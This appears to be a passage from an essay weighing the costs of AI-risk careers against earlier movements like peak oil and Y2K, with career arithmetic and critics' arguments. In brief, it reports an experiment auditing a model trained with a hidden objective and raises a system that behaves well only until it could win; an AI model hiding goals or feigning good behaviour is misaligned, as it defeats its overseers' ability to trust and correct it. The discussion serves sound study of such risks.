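Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of effective altruists found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Most who switched left global poverty, and most moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The survey therefore shows that members can enter the field, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they can leave it. It also missed anyone who had left the movement.

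*Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (Ngo, 2021) describes one career in more detail. Ngo took a master's degree in machine learning and spent two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He had expected the arguments for the work to make more sense once he worked in the field, but some of its basic premises still seemed unresolved or mistaken. He also found that he disliked the detailed work of engineering. He left for a doctorate in philosophy, kept writing about AI risk, and concluded that he had spent too much time with other effective altruists. He was able to leave the job, but he had not tried to leave the cause. Peakists could leave an online forum unnoticed, but someone whose friends, employer and funder all share a forecast has to explain why she is leaving.

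AI safety is better prepared to be wrong, at least about dates, than the peak oil groups, which counted on events to prove them right. Todd plans for three cases: AI that can do its own research arrives within a couple of years and AGI by about 2030, this happens in the early 2030s instead, or progress stalls, perhaps for decades. The philosopher Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Ord wants governments to prepare for an early arrival while they build treaties and institutions that may take many years.

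These plans cover the risk that AI will come later than expected, but they do little for someone who finds that powerful AI has arrived and was never very dangerous. Todd imagines people resting after a safe arrival, but as a reward for having helped to make it safe. The peakists could also push back their predicted date, but they had much more trouble admitting that the peak might not lead to collapse.

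### What the remedies can cost

Nothing done in the name of AI safety compares with the coercion in India and China. So far, critics mainly allege that the field has taken talent from other causes, that some of its proposals are dangerous, and that its warnings sped up the race to build AI.

Arepo, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money spent on AI might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. This opportunity cost exists even if every AI project is harmless. But 1,100 people is a small number, and some of them would otherwise have been building AI rather than campaigning against nuclear weapons.

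Arepo also worries about calls to race China, sabotage rival AI projects or bomb data centres. Another commenter, Mjreard, replied that very little of the movement's money goes to people who propose such things, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky was only describing what his strategy implied. Arepo is right to reject this defence of Yudkowsky, because he was making a recommendation.

Milder measures can do harm too. Todd would like a pause of a year or two if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Such a pause could delay new medicines, as Pessimists Archive warned. A longer pause would do more harm, but governments could end it once they had better evidence, whereas India's government could not undo the sterilizations of 1976.

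Marcus makes the charge about the race. He thinks the free publicity made the AI companies rich on a promise they had not kept and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute over military contracts, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to let the armed forces use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which signed terms that Marcus considers weak. Marcus also fears that the drama hides present harms such as cybercrime and faked pornography, and that nobody will listen when real AGI approaches.

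The example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive, and he names no official who acted because of a warning. A government can want a useful military tool without believing that it will end the world. The companies also have a simpler source of money, since customers now pay for much of their growth. By Todd's rough figures, each generation of models has brought in about five times the revenue of the one before, which pays for five times as many chips. Chips have also doubled in efficiency about every two years, so the next model gets roughly ten times the computing power. Warnings are more likely to have mattered before the companies had customers, when founders and early investors had little else to go on.

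### Where the comparison breaks down

Mjreard argues that effective altruists can reasonably concentrate on AI because they are a tiny part of society. With a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, he says, the movement can stake its effort on something that may matter enormously and that nobody else is working on effectively. He thinks a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade is enough to justify this.

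This is a good reply to anyone who fears that society has bet on one forecast. Millions of other people still grow food, treat the sick and negotiate over nuclear weapons. It is less reassuring to the members, who bear the loss themselves, or to causes that relied on 80,000 Hours for recruits. The sums have also grown since he wrote in December 2025.

Arepo disputes the 10% threshold because its significance depends on how likely and how bad other disasters are. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving this decade, and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it does. That makes the risk of extinction from AI 2%. Now suppose other catastrophes have a 1% chance of occurring each year, or nearly 10% over the decade, and that each would do half as much lasting damage as extinction. Together they would be equivalent to an almost 5% risk of extinction. On these figures, which partly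 follow the more pessimistic estimates Arepo mentions, the other dangers are more than twice as large. AI could still be the better cause if each extra person achieved more there, but that needs a separate argument.

Another objection to the comparison is that some AI safety work would be useful even if no catastrophe were coming. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. A hospital or bank would want such checks whether or not it feared extinction. The same is true of work on computer security and on how often AI agents break rules. In this respect the field looks more like Y2K remediation, whose repaired payroll systems kept their value, than like peak-oil activism.

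The more useful a piece of work is to ordinary customers, the more likely companies are to do it without help from people worried about extinction. A sceptical forum commenter makes this point about research into the internal workings of models, which companies need because customers distrust a system nobody understands. A researcher who wants her work to matter whether or not the forecast is right will often find that somebody would have paid for it anyway, though she may still have sped it up. Few companies would do work that only makes sense if superhuman AI is coming, so she would be harder to replace there, but little of that work would be useful if the forecast failed.

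*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, suggests that the movement did damage by being right, while the comparison assumes that a movement has most to fear from being wrong. People worried about AI helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. They meant it as a safety technique, but it turned raw language models into helpful assistants that companies could sell. Some of them also worked out early how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei pressed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for a single model while many colleagues doubted it would work. He later left to found Anthropic, which now builds some of the most capable models.

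henryaj admits that all this might have happened without them. Even so, arriving a year or two earlier would leave less time for laws and safety research to catch up. No earlier movement faced this danger. Ehrlich could not bring on a famine by describing one, and peakists did not use up the oil. People who fear a technology enough to study it closely may be the ones best able to build it, so the record of failed forecasts leaves out what could be the largest cost of an AI risk career.

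### A career that starts in 2026

Todd would advise a 25-year-old with a computer science degree who decides in 2026 to work on AI risk not to plan for the shortest timeline. He thinks most young people should build up skills first and aim at a slightly later date, because someone with ten years' experience in government may be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

His advice depends heavily on how much she would gain from training. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the decisive moment comes within three years, and that work done in time for it counts five times as much because so few people are ready. If she starts at once, her expected contribution is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. Training first means she contributes nothing if the moment comes early but is ten times as effective otherwise, which gives 0.7 × 10 = 7. If training makes her only three times as effective,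 the total is 2.1, and starting now is slightly better.

In 2036 she is 35 and no catastrophe has come. What should she conclude? The table below uses invented numbers. It assumes she first saw a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2036, and a 20% chance that it would be catastrophic if nobody worked on safety. She thought the whole field's work would cut the 20% to 15%.

| By 2036 | Verdict | Chance, judged in 2026 | Chance, given no catastrophe |
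|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman AI yet | Postponed, or refuted if it is never coming | 50% | 54% |
| Superhuman AI, harmless even without the safety work | Refuted | 40% | 43% |
| Superhuman AI, harmless because of the safety work | Averted | 2.5% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Borne out | 7.5% | – |

She can rule out the last row and will probably know whether she is in the first, although people may disagree about what counts as superhuman. If AI has stalled, she can say the early dates were wrong, but she has learned almost nothing about the danger, because nobody has built the kind of AI she feared. Ord's median date of 2038 would still be in the future.

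If superhuman AI does exist, someone who chose a career in AI risk in 2026 faces the prevention paradox. Even on her own assumptions, there is a 94% chance that the AI would have been harmless without anyone's help. The work may still have been worth doing, because it removed a 2.5% chance that the AI would kill billions of people. She can reasonably believe both that she chose well and that her field probably averted nothing.

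To improve on these odds, an AI risk researcher would need a comparison like the one with countries that did little about Y2K. She could check whether systems behaved worse at companies that ignored her field's methods. The results would be harder to interpret if every company had copied the same training methods, just as unnoticed repairs by Italian utilities complicated the Y2K comparison. A system might also behave well only until it could win. Audits like Anthropic's might find such a hidden objective, but only if auditors could examine the system from the inside.

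Suppose that for ten years she earned $50,000 a year less than she would have in industry. She has lost $500,000 under every verdict. The verdicts differ in what else she has lost and what she has achieved.

- If the danger is postponed, her experience may become more valuable later. But she may be out of work now, because donors rarely wait twenty years for a forecast.
- If it is refuted, she has also lost the good she could have done in another cause. Her technical skills may still earn a high salary, unless AI has taken over that work too.
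- If it is averted, she has lost only the money and has helped to save a great many lives. Hardly anyone will believe her, and she can't be sure of it herself.

Some of her contemporaries may lose more. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so for each person who spends ten years in the field, others will spend a year or two preparing and never get in. Todd advises people without an offer to learn a useful skill anywhere that will teach it, such as a start-up or a government department. Applicants who do that will have lost little by 2036, while those who keep taking short courses that only AI safety employers recognise will have lost the most.

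### Hedges and stated thresholds

People in the movement have proposed several ways to limit these losses. One is Todd's "ABZ" framework for planning under deep uncertainty, which SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* featured in July 2026. Plan A is the path a person most wants to try, plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and plan Z is a safe fallback if everything goes wrong. A job in the AI industry would be a poor plan Z for an AI safety researcher, because both careers could fail together.

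Ngo recommends spending a year or two as an engineer elsewhere before joining a safety group. He thinks this reduces expected impact only slightly, since experienced staff have to spend so much time supervising beginners, and it also gives a young person contacts outside the movement. One reader had the opposite experience. He spent years in an academic philosophy programme and felt that almost all his best work in that time came from side projects.

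Donations are a simpler hedge. If the 25-year-old gave $10,000 a year to buy malaria nets, GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life implies that she would save about 18 children by 2036, whatever happened with AI. Todd, however, thinks people who consider AI the most pressing problem should donate to it as well as work on it, unless money is far less useful there than labour. He is right if she cares only about the total good she expects to do and trusts her estimate of the danger. If she suspects that she and everyone around her may be making the same mistake, the nets are a sensible use of some of her money.

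Organisations can hedge by saying in advance what would change their minds. untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to do so, partly to show people in other causes that its shift was reversible. 80,000 Hours has said only that its threshold for changing course is "reasonably high". Koehler, who works there, has written that it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a chosen path with enough focus to succeed. A published threshold would help, since staff could concentrate on the work until the agreed date and then have to reconsider.

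In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) predicted how people would avoid reconsidering their forecasts. Some would say that AI had been on course until safety advocates slowed it down, which amounts to claiming that the disaster was averted. Others would keep moving the date. Bouchard accepts that forecasters sometimes have good reason to move a date, but thinks they should re-examine their original assumptions each time. 80,000 Hours later moved its own date back but kept its strategy.

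Bouchard hoped that a crash in AI shares would prompt the rethink, but a crash would be a poor trigger because a technology can keep spreading after its shares collapse, as the internet did after 2000. Bouchard also wrote that generative AI had little financial value to businesses, but five months later Todd reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026.

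Investment totals and benchmark scores measure only how fast AI is improving, so an organisation could meet every threshold based on them and still be wrong about the danger. A better commitment would also cover how AI behaves. For example, a funder could promise to cut its grants if, by 2032, independent testers find that models trained without special safety methods break their instructions no more often than those trained with such methods. That result would not prove that a superhuman system would be safe, but it would give the funder a reason to stop paying for those methods while the staff were still young enough to change careers.
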